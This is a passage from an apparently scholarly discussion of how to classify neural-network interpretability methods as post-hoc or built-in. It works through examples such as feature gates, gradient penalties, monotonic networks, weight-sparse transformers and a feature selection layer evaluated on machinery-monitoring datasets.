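Keeping the gates changes the deployed function. With gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the pump network's prediction for the readings (1, 1, 1) falls from 3 to 2.6. In a feedforward network, the effect is the same as editing the first layer. If W holds the first layer's weights and diag(g) is a matrix with the gates on its diagonal, then

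W(g ⊙ x) = (W·diag(g))x.

The gated pump network is therefore equivalent to one with no gates and first-layer weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Gating leaves the original network's stored parameters unchanged, but the deployed model behaves as if they had changed.

The best solution is to classify the two uses separately. Gates that a user removes are a post-hoc explanation of the original network, while gates that stay are part of a new model. The second use is closer to model renovation, even though the rest of the network never adapted to the gates. Ji and colleagues make a similar distinction between post-hoc methods, which measure each input's contribution after training, and self-interpretable networks, which use the contributions as a step in making the prediction.

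The effect of removing the gates later depends on the data. Going by the F1 scores above, removal would lower F1 by 0.028 on the breast data and raise it by 0.003 on the spam data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, write that post-hoc methods are guaranteed not to affect a model's performance, but this guarantee holds for these gates only if the user removes them.

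This ambiguity rarely arises with explanations of single predictions. For example, Fan and colleagues' saliency category includes a method that learns a mask over one image to find the smallest region to delete. The optimiser adjusts the mask and leaves the network fixed, much as it does with Suwa and colleagues' gates, but nobody would deploy a mask that fits only one image. The gates are the same for every input, so keeping them is an option.

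### Søgaard's objections to the division

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is a problem, partly because it imposes two classes on a continuum. Researchers might train a probe alongside the network from the start, after the network is finished, or during the network's last epoch, the final pass through the training data. Søgaard asks whether a probe trained during the last epoch would be intrinsic or post-hoc.

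We can resolve part of this by asking which parameters changed. If the probe's errors update only the probe, the network ends up exactly as it would have without it, so it doesn't matter that the two were trained at the same time. If the errors also update the network, the probe has influenced the deployed function. Søgaard's objection still applies in this case, because one epoch of influence may change the function only slightly. Researchers could compare the predictions of networks trained with and without the probe, but any threshold for calling the method intrinsic would be arbitrary.

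His other example is TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples using copies of the network saved during training. It updates no parameters and does not change the final network, so it counts as post-hoc under the three questions. But it cannot be used on a network whose developers kept no such copies. The questions do not cover what a method needs from the training process, just as they do not cover the particular pooling layer that class activation maps need.

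Søgaard also objects that "post-hoc" has two meanings. He calls a method global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, as a probe does, and local otherwise. For a global method, "post-hoc" means after training. For a local method, such as a gradient, it means after inference, once the network has made a prediction. A gradient computed halfway through training is therefore post-hoc only in the second sense. Fan and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by always using the end of training as the reference point in their definition.

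| Method | Parameters updated for the importance or explanation | Deployed function changes | Removable without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | No | Yes |
| Lasso | All the model's coefficients | Yes | No, the model needs refitting |
| Probe on a frozen network | The probe's | No | Yes |
| Gates on a frozen network, then removed | The gates | No | Yes |
| Gates on a frozen network, kept | The gates | Yes | Depends on the data |
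| Probe that also adjusts the network in the last epoch | The probe's and the network's | Yes, perhaps slightly | The probe is, but its influence remains |
| TracIn | None | No | Yes |

None of these answers determines whether an explanation is faithful or how accurate the model is, though many researchers expect the timing to predict both. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) rejects the beliefs of two camps. One believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the other that this constraint is unnecessary and too restrictive for competitive performance.

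### Whether a perfect explanation would be the model itself

Fan and colleagues argue that a fully accurate explanation would be the original model. Rudin (2018) makes a very similar argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that "explanations must be wrong". Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. If this separate model were completely faithful, it could replace the black box, and because people can understand it, the black box would have been interpretable all along. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that users who cannot tell which cases are wrong have no reason to trust it.

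Even such a separate model can match every prediction and still be unfaithful, which makes the problem worse than Fan and colleagues' argument suggests. The rule 2x₁ + x₃ agrees with the pump network in all four cases that occur, but it never uses the second sensor, which the network does use. Rudin gives a more serious example. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history may be easy to imitate with a rule based on race, because race correlates with both. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

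The argument does not cover gradients and counterfactuals, which can be exactly correct. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that even exactly correct explanations can be nearly useless. They consider all the functions that fit the user's background knowledge and the model's prediction at one point, and the smaller set that also fits the explanation. They call the explanation informative if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of inputs, the smaller set allows fewer combinations of predictions than the larger one.

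Suppose a function of one input has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at x = 0. If the user knows only that the function is differentiable, its value at x = 1 could be anything, because the function may bend immediately after 0. If the user also knows that its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the value at x = 1 must lie between 0.75 and 1.25. The slope is correct in both cases, but it helps predict what the model will do elsewhere only when the user knows the bound.

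Günther and colleagues show that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and that Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. These explanations become informative when the functions are simple enough, for instance when the trees are shallow. This supports Rudin's preference for simple models but not her claim that explanations must be wrong. It also suggests accompanying a post-hoc explanation with a guarantee about how sharply the model can change, a remedy she does not discuss.

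Building the explanation into the model does not guarantee faithfulness either. Madsen and colleagues quote the view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They point to attention weights, on which several papers have reached contradictory conclusions. They also note that often only part of an intrinsically interpretable model is transparent. For example, a network may answer a question by producing a readable sequence of steps, such as finding, filtering and taking a maximum, but how it produces those steps remains opaque.

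Timing affects what we can conclude from a gate of exactly zero. Such a gate guarantees that the prediction does not depend on that input, whatever the rest of the network does, but only if the gate stays in the deployed model. Without its gates, the pump network responds equally to both vibration sensors, even though their gates could have been 1.8 and 0.

Explanations that are not fully faithful may still help people. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone. It also acknowledges studies in which explanations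 made human–AI teams perform worse or made people more likely to defer to the machine, so we cannot tell from a method's class alone whether its explanations will help.

Even full faithfulness is not enough for every purpose. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not show how the phenomenon itself works. A pump model that computes 2x₁ + x₃ predicts wear perfectly, and a faithful explanation would give the second sensor no importance, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that vibration there has nothing to do with wear.

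### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Besides questioning their faithfulness, Rudin argues that explanations are often too incomplete to be useful. In one of her examples, an image's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" look essentially the same. She also argues that a black box is hard to combine with information it lacks. COMPAS, for example, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this.

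Complicated models also make mistakes in use more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

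Rudin argues for models whose form people can understand, such as short rule lists and sparse linear models. Learning importance scores during training is not enough. A deep network with a jointly trained row of gates has one readable layer, but the later layers are as hard to follow as they would be without the gates. Being ad-hoc therefore does not by itself give an embedded importance method the benefits Rudin describes.

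### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm would have. Fan and colleagues accept that there is generally a trade-off, but mention an interpretable two-layer additive model that won a contest organised by the credit-scoring company FICO.

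Whether there is a trade-off between performance and interpretability remains an open question, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off "contentious". Much of the recent evidence comes from tabular data. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated modern generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. According to Billa and colleagues, the results are strong evidence against a general trade-off, though they cover only some kinds of interpretable model.

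Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. In regression, where the target is a number, explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. In classification, no method was consistently ahead. Methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. The comparison included no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable method instead.

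Evidence on interpretable neural networks is also fairly encouraging. *XNNTab* (2025) presents one for tabular data that beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched all the black-box baselines on two datasets but was slightly less accurate than two tree-based black boxes on another. Its comparison with the newest neural networks is less reliable, because the figures for those networks come from other papers with different training procedures.

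Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a small trade-off and argue that it favours black boxes. They turned post-hoc explanations into predictors by reading off each input's effect and adding these up. The table shows how well various predictors separated the classes on real data, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

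| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of four kinds of black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from Shapley values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The predictor rebuilt from Shapley values did almost as well as the additive model, so Selbæk and Hammer suggest that a user can have the accuracy of a black box and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. But predicting the outcome well doesn't show that the rebuilt predictor matches the black box. It accounted for about 80% of the variance in the black box's predictions.

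The missing part matters because it includes interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more inputs together. In the earlier coin-flip example, each flip has an average effect of zero, so a predictor that adds up these effects always gives the same answer. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that interactions are also why the black box is more accurate than the additive model. These explanations therefore leave out the source of the black box's extra accuracy.

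Their results for neural networks are less favourable when inputs are correlated. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, a predictor built from each input's average effect accounted for about 90% of the variance in a random forest's predictions, but only 54% for a neural network. They suggest, but did not test, that the neural network does worse because computing the average effects involves combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, for which its output can be far too high or too low. Permutation importance has the same weakness on the pump's paired sensors.

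## Second decision: did the method change the training objective or the network?

A built-in method can be an interpretable representation, a model renovation or both. You can tell which by comparing the formulas that the network computes at prediction time with and without the method. If the formulas differ only in their learned numbers, the method changed the training objective, which makes it an interpretable representation. If the method adds an operation to the formula, it changed the network, which makes it a model renovation.

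The pump network computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + max(0, w₃x₃) whether or not its designer trained it with an L1 penalty. Adding gates introduces extra multiplications, so the first term becomes max(0, w₁g₁x₁ + w₂g₂x₂). Someone could later merge each gate into the weight beside it, but the gate still counts as a new operation because the designer keeps it separate so that people can read it.

### Methods that add a term to the loss

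Like any generative adversarial network, InfoGAN trains a generator G against a discriminator D, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divide the generator's random numbers into ordinary noise z and a code c. They cannot compute the mutual information between code and image directly, because it depends on the unknown probability of each code given an image. They therefore train another network, Q, to guess the code from the image. The training objective is

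min over G and Q, max over D, of V(D, G) − λ·L, where L = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c).

Here V is the usual objective over which the generator and discriminator compete, x is a generated image, E is an average, and H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image. L cannot exceed the true mutual information between the code and the image, so a high L guarantees that the image carries a lot of information about the code.

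With ten equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30. If Q can only guess, it gives the right code a probability of 0.1, and L is −2.30 + 2.30 = 0. If Q always gives the right code a probability of 0.9, L is about 2.20. On MNIST, L quickly reached its maximum of 2.30, while an ordinary network's images contained little information about the code. In a version with one ten-way code and two continuous ones, the ten-way code mostly determined which digit was drawn. Matching each of its values to a digit produced a classifier with a 5% error rate on real digits, although training had used no labels.

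InfoGAN is an interpretable representation rather than a model renovation, even though it adds a component, Q. The generator draws images without Q, using the same formula G(z, c) as an ordinary generator with the same inputs.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on input gradients:

λ · Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²,

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n. Aₙᵢ is 1 if an annotator has marked input i as irrelevant to that example, and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues describe A as a mask "to be optimized", but in the main version of the method people supply it.

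Suppose an engineer marks the pump's second vibration sensor as irrelevant and adds a penalty on (∂ŷ/∂x₂)² to the training loss. Wherever the vibration neuron is active, this gradient is w₂, so the penalty moves the weights on the two sensors from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The predictions stay perfect, and the form of the network's formula doesn't change.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's shade indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. With a penalty on the patches, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as that architecture reached on digits without patches.

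The method also has a version for when nobody can say which inputs are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another network with a penalty on those inputs. Repeating this gives networks that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with patches, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy.

Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty is built in, because the optimiser updates the whole network to reduce it and nobody can remove its effect without retraining. Under this test it counts as an interpretable representation, although Fan and colleagues put it under saliency, a post-hoc class, presumably because gradients are a common saliency method. Its purpose leaves some doubt about this classification. Fan and colleagues require the extra term to serve interpretability, but Ross and colleagues mainly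 want the network to rely on the right inputs, and such a network may be no easier to read.

Other loss terms make a network's internal values sparse. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and each position in the list, called a dimension, is hard to interpret. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, one of the dimensions with the most extreme values for "mathematics" also has extreme values for "kashmir", "algorithms" and "heat". *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) converts lists of 300 numbers into lists of 1,000, with only a few active for any one word. One of the dimensions active for "mathematics" is also high for "equations", "theory" and "quantum".

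They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer, and added two penalties to the reconstruction error:

Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)²  and  the average over all words of Σₕ Zₕ(1 − Zₕ),

where Zₕ is the activation of hidden unit h for one word and ρₕ is its average over all words. The first penalises units that are too active on average. A unit could avoid it by giving 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse at all. The second penalty discourages this, since an activation of 0.15 costs 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13, while activations of 0 and 1 cost nothing. Including it made the GloVe version 22% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

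Fan and colleagues classify SPINE as an interpretable representation, and the penalties fit that class. But the second penalty makes sense only for activations between 0 and 1, so Subramanian and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a version capped at 1. Fan and colleagues give a purpose-built activation function as an example of model renovation, so SPINE belongs to both classes.

### Non-negative weights and monotonicity

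Training data often cannot rule out weights that make no sense. The pump's vibration sensors always agree, so weights of 3 and −1 fit the data as well as 1 and 1, even though the −1 implies that a higher reading on the second sensor means less wear. Requiring every weight to be zero or more excludes this solution. According to Fan and colleagues, Chorowski and Zurada argued that non-negative weights improve interpretability because neurons cannot cancel one another out. The constraint still allows both (1, 1) and (2, 0), so it does not determine how important each sensor is.

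Non-negative weights also make the network monotonic if the activation functions never decrease. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this the oldest and simplest way to achieve monotonicity in neural networks, but notes that it makes the whole network convex when the activation functions are convex, as the ReLU and other common ones are. The slope of a convex network can never decrease, so the network could not fit a curve where wear rises quickly with temperature and then levels off. The remedy is to design new activation functions, which changes the network as well as the weights.

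Monotonic networks may also need to be much larger than unconstrained ones, as *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves. It gives a four-layer construction that approximates any monotonic function of d inputs between 0 and 1 to within ε, using

(d + 2) · (L√d / ε)^d

neurons, where L limits how steep the function is. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 800 neurons for two inputs and about 26,000 for three.

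Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, leave the network unchanged and add a penalty to the loss:

Σₙ max(0, −Σⱼ ∂f(xₙ)/∂xⱼ),

where j runs over the inputs that should never lower the prediction. Adding the gradients together before applying the penalty can hide violations. With weights of 3 and −1, the gradients for the pump's two vibration sensors add up to 2, so the penalty is zero even though the second sensor has the wrong effect. Penalising each gradient separately would catch this.

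They compared the penalty with deep lattice networks, whose architecture guarantees monotonicity. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that a lattice stores a function's values at grid points and interpolates between them. For example, a function with one input and stored values of 0, 1 and 3 can only rise. Deep lattice networks stack layers that each preserve monotonicity.

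One dataset was used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, where more education should never lower the prediction. The other was used to predict whether airline customers buy an extra, where a higher price should never raise the prediction.

| Measure | Income: lattice network | Income: penalty | Airline: lattice network | Airline: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
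| Share of cases without a violation | 1.000 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Running time in seconds | 5,586 | 338 | 7,770 | 1,375 |

The penalty was much faster and about as accurate, but for roughly one person in seven, there was some point at which more education lowered the predicted chance of a high income. A bank using this model could not promise applicants that more education never counts against them. Gupta and colleagues see some advantage in this flexibility, because the correlation between education and income is only 0.33 in the data and the lattice network may miss real exceptions.

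Fan and colleagues cite deep lattice networks as an example of interpretable representation. Under this test, they are a model renovation, because they interpolate between stored values, which ordinary networks do not do. The penalty added to the training objective is an interpretable representation.

An engineer can also obtain a guarantee by checking an ordinary ReLU network after training. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) divides a deep network into two-layer blocks and verifies that each one is monotonic. If every block passes, the whole network is monotonic, but a monotonic network can still fail the check if some of its blocks are not monotonic. This guarantee requires no new operation in the network, so a guaranteed property does not by itself show that a method changed the network.

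### Weight-sparse transformers

Most language models are transformers, which normally have very few weights of exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. The models learned to predict the next token, a word or fragment of text, in Python code.

After each ordinary training step, the researchers set every weight in each matrix to zero except those with the largest absolute values. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights. If a step produces 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the last two become 0. The optimiser still computes gradients for them, so the next step might produce 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The third weight would then return and the second would become 0. The share of weights kept fell gradually from 100% to its target over the first half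 of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Unlike an L1 penalty, this procedure sets the exact number of non-zero weights and does not shrink the ones it keeps.

Gao and colleagues judged interpretability by the size of the model's circuits, the parts of the network that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they found the circuit by training switches on every neuron and channel, as in Fan and colleagues' example of model inspection, except that switched-off parts output their average value instead of zero. The size of a circuit is the number of non-zero weights connecting the remaining parts when the loss on the task is 0.15. Finding circuits is a post-hoc analysis, so even a model built to be interpretable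 needed post-hoc analysis before people could understand it.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string ends.

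The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit. However, the researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

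When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers and cannot easily skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both the extra computation and this limit on size as problems.

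*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) later tested whether people can understand individual weights without first choosing a task. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model describe the places in the text where this changed the predictions. A description passed if restoring the weight only in those places undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had descriptions that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%, because those models had the same architecture and training text. Sparsity helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

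*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same kind of training to transformers with about 416 million parameters, which learn to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Its models range from dense to 90% sparse. The sparsest keeps 10% of its weights, a share 100 times larger than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The study treats sparsity both as a convenience, because smaller circuits are easier to extract and compare, and as something that may affect what researchers conclude about circuits.

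### Where a hard constraint belongs

Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights and the largest activations. They select the weights during training, and the finished model then multiplies by its weight matrices like any other transformer. They select the activations with a function called AbsTopK, which usually keeps the largest quarter by absolute value. For example, it turns (3, −5, 1, 2) into (0, −5, 0, 0). This selection happens at every prediction and depends on the input, so it is a new operation and therefore a model renovation. The complete model belongs to both classes, but it is less obvious where the weight constraint belongs.

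There is a good case for calling the weight-sparsity constraint a model renovation. Fan and colleagues write that the loss for an interpretable representation must contain a regularisation term, and this constraint adds none. A zero weight is equivalent to a missing connection, so the finished network could be drawn with a different structure that leaves those connections out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls weight sparsity an "explicit structural constraint".

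The case for interpretable representation is that the formula keeps its form, and ordinary training could in principle have found the same weights. A hard constraint is also equivalent to an extreme regularisation term. For example, requiring w ≥ 0 gives the same solution as adding a term that is 0 when w ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise. Gao and colleagues tried penalising the number of non-zero weights instead of using their constraint. The penalty gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity but produced the same kind of network, so it would be strange to put the two versions in different classes.

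Convolutional layers are a problem for this argument. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, yet people consider it a different architecture. They also consider additive networks a different architecture, although these are equivalent to fully connected networks with zero weights between the parts that handle different inputs. The designer chooses the connections in both cases before training, whereas a weight-sparse transformer learns which connections to keep during training.

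The best rule is therefore to classify a hard constraint on weights as an interpretable representation unless the designer fixes the connections in advance or adds a new operation. By this rule, non-negative weights and weight-sparse training are interpretable representations, but non-negative weights combined with new activation functions belong to both classes.

| Method | New operation at prediction time | Property guaranteed | Class by this test | Class given by Fan and colleagues |
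|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | None | No | Interpretable representation | Interpretable representation |
| Input-gradient penalty | None | No | Interpretable representation | Saliency |
| SPINE | Capped ReLU | Activations from 0 to 1, but not sparsity | Both | Interpretable representation |
| Non-negative weights | None | Yes | Interpretable representation | Interpretable representation |
| Monotonicity penalty | None | No | Interpretable representation | Not discussed |
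| Deep lattice network | Interpolation | Yes | Model renovation | Interpretable representation |
| Weight-sparse training | None | Yes | Interpretable representation | Published later |
| AbsTopK | Selection of activations | Yes | Model renovation | Published later |

An interpretable representation may guarantee the property it promotes or only encourage it, so anyone recording a method's class should also note which it does. Even a guaranteed property may not be enough for a user. For example, weight-sparse training guarantees the number of zero weights, but people still have to find out what the remaining weights do.

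## A feature selection layer classified and tested

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues designed their feature selection layer for monitoring machinery, where engineers want to know which sensors a network depends on. They hoped to get a ranking of the inputs from the network itself, without a second model or a loss of accuracy.

### From equal gates to a ranking

The layer puts a gate in front of each of the n inputs and adds no bias. Every gate starts at 1/n, because the designers assume no prior knowledge of which inputs matter. The optimiser then trains the gates together with all the other weights, and the user ranks the inputs by their final gate values.

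The loss also gains a penalty,

λ·|Σgᵢ − 1|,

where gᵢ is the gate on input i and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the gates add up to 1, as they do at the start, and grows as their sum moves away from 1 in either direction. If no gate is negative, a user can read the gates as shares of a total.

In the pump network, each gate would start at 1/3. If the other weights were 1, the network would predict 1 instead of 3 for the readings (1, 1, 1). The optimiser could correct this by raising every gate to 1, which adds 2λ to the penalty, or by tripling the weights behind the gates, which adds nothing. The penalty therefore favours tripling the weights. Gate values can mislead partly because other weights can compensate for them in this way.

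Figueroa Barraza and colleagues are only partly right to expect the penalty to set the gates of irrelevant inputs to zero, as an L1 penalty would. An L1 penalty always pushes positive gates down, but this one does so only while their sum is above 1. Below 1, it pushes every gate up, including those on useless inputs. The penalty is zero for both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so it doesn't favour the sparser set. For the same reason, it cannot provide another benefit they mention, preventing the gates from all having the same value.

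A useless input may still end up with a small gate. If training raises the useful gates, the sum of the gates exceeds 1 and the penalty lowers them all, but only the useful ones improve the predictions enough to rise again. Suwa and colleagues, who adapted the layer to frozen models, used an ordinary L1 penalty instead.

### Where the method belongs

The method is ad-hoc because the gates are trained together with the rest of the network and stay in the deployed model. If the pump network had gates of 1/3 and weights of 3 after training, deleting the gates would triple every prediction.

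Like other gates with a penalty, the method belongs to both ad-hoc classes, because the layer is a model renovation and the penalty is an interpretable representation. The penalty's purpose also fits the second class, since Figueroa Barraza and colleagues want users to sort the gates "without interpretation ambiguity".

The 2021 paper calls the method ad-hoc but does not assign it to either of the two classes. The doctoral thesis *Frameworks for Interpretability of Deep Learning-Based Prognostics and Health Management* (Figueroa Barraza, 2023) finds elements of both, citing the regularisation for one and the added layer for the other.

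The thesis also calls the method embedded. This is correct in the wider sense of the term, because the layer ranks the inputs without having to discard any. To decide how many to keep, the user tests the network with different numbers of top-ranked inputs. This step resembles a wrapper method, except that the user doesn't retrain the network for each subset.

### The ranking quality score

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues also proposed a way to score rankings. They run the trained network on test data with only the top-ranked input available, then with the top two, and so on, masking the rest. The ranking quality score, or RQS, combines the results:

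RQS = 2·Σ(n·PMₙ) / (maxPM·N(N + 1)),

where N is the number of inputs, PMₙ is the performance with the top n of them, and maxPM is the highest performance reached. A score of 1 means that the first input alone gives the best performance and adding the others changes nothing.

Suppose a network has four inputs and its performance with one, two, three and four of them is 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The sum is 0.5 + 1.6 + 3.0 + 4.0 = 9.1, so the RQS is 18.2/20 = 0.91. If performance rises more slowly, from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the sum is 6.8 and the RQS is 0.68.

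Because the formula multiplies each performance by n, it gives the least weight to the top of the ranking. With 100 inputs, the first ten steps carry only 55 of the 5,050 units of weight. A ranking could start with ten useless inputs and still score 0.99 if performance was perfect from the eleventh onwards. The RQS is therefore a poor guide for an engineer who can afford only ten sensors.

The lowest scores also depend on the number of inputs. If performance is zero until the last input is added, the RQS is 2/(N + 1), which is 0.02 for 100 inputs but 0.18 for ten. Scores from datasets with different numbers of inputs are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing by maxPM also lets a network with poor predictions have a high RQS, so Figueroa Barraza and colleagues recommend considering the score alongside performance.

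They measure performance relative to a plain network, which has the same hidden layers but no gates and receives every input. For classification, they divide the F1 score of the network under test by the plain network's. For regression, they divide the plain network's mean squared error by that of the network under test. In both cases, a value above 1 means the network under test performed better than the plain network.

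### Tests on bearings, engines and a gas plant

All four tests used networks with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons.

| Test | Inputs | What the network predicts | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 100 | Which of 12 conditions a bearing is in | 8,004 | 883 |
| Turbofan set FD001 | 14 | Remaining useful life of an engine | 20,631 | 13,096 |
| Turbofan set FD004 | 14 | Remaining useful life of an engine | 61,249 | 41,214 |
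| Gas plant | 10 | Carbon dioxide left in the treated gas | 4,732 | 1,183 |

The bearing data come from Case Western Reserve University, where researchers machined faults of various sizes into the balls and rings of a motor's bearings and recorded the vibrations. The 100 inputs are statistics calculated from those recordings, and many of them overlap, as the maximum and peak-to-peak amplitudes do. The turbofan data are NASA simulations of jet engines wearing out, with noise added to the sensor readings. FD001 has one operating condition and one type of fault, while FD004 has six conditions and two types of fault. The gas plant is a real offshore installation that uses chemicals called amines to remove carbon dioxide from natural gas.

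The comparison methods included two filters, mutual information and ReliefF. ReliefF gives an input a high score if it differs between similar samples from different classes but not between similar samples from the same class. A variant, RReliefF, handles regression. Another method was a random forest, whose scores are embedded in the forest but here ranked inputs for a neural network, so in effect the forest acted as a filter. The last was AFS, which trains a small attention network for each input, in two versions that differ in the width of one layer.

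The table gives each method's RQS, followed in brackets by the number of inputs it needed to reach 95% of its own best performance.

| Method | Bearings | FD001 | FD004 | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection layer | 0.9754 (29) | 0.9216 (9) | 0.1750 (14) | 0.7755 (8) |
| Mutual information | 0.7215 (85) | 0.6786 (14) | 0.1524 (14) | 0.7582 (8) |
| ReliefF or RReliefF | 0.8630 (63) | 0.8730 (10) | 0.1545 (14) | 0.5676 (9) |
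| Random forest | 0.8346 (80) | 0.8465 (12) | 0.1715 (14) | 0.6596 (8) |
| AFS | 0.7127 (92) | 0.7821 (13) | 0.1679 (14) | 0.4946 (10) |
| AFS 2 | 0.7466 (87) | 0.7560 (13) | 0.1726 (14) | 0.4126 (10) |

The layer had the highest RQS in every test, with its largest lead on the bearings. The network with the layer also slightly outperformed the plain network on the bearings, with a relative performance of 1.0014 using 44 inputs. That is about one more correct answer on 883 test samples, and Figueroa Barraza and colleagues call the difference inconclusive. They also found the best number of inputs by comparing scores on the test data, which tends to inflate the best score slightly.

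On FD001, the methods ranked some sensors very differently. The layer ranked the ratio of fuel flow to compressor pressure first, while AFS ranked it last. Mutual information ranked two measures of core speed lowest, and performance with its ranking jumped only when they were added. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues conclude that core speed is not very informative on its own but is very useful in combination with other inputs. The layer ranked one measure of core speed second and the other seventh. It reached a relative performance of 1.0104, but the two versions of AFS did better with all 14 inputs, at 1.0515 and 1.0392.

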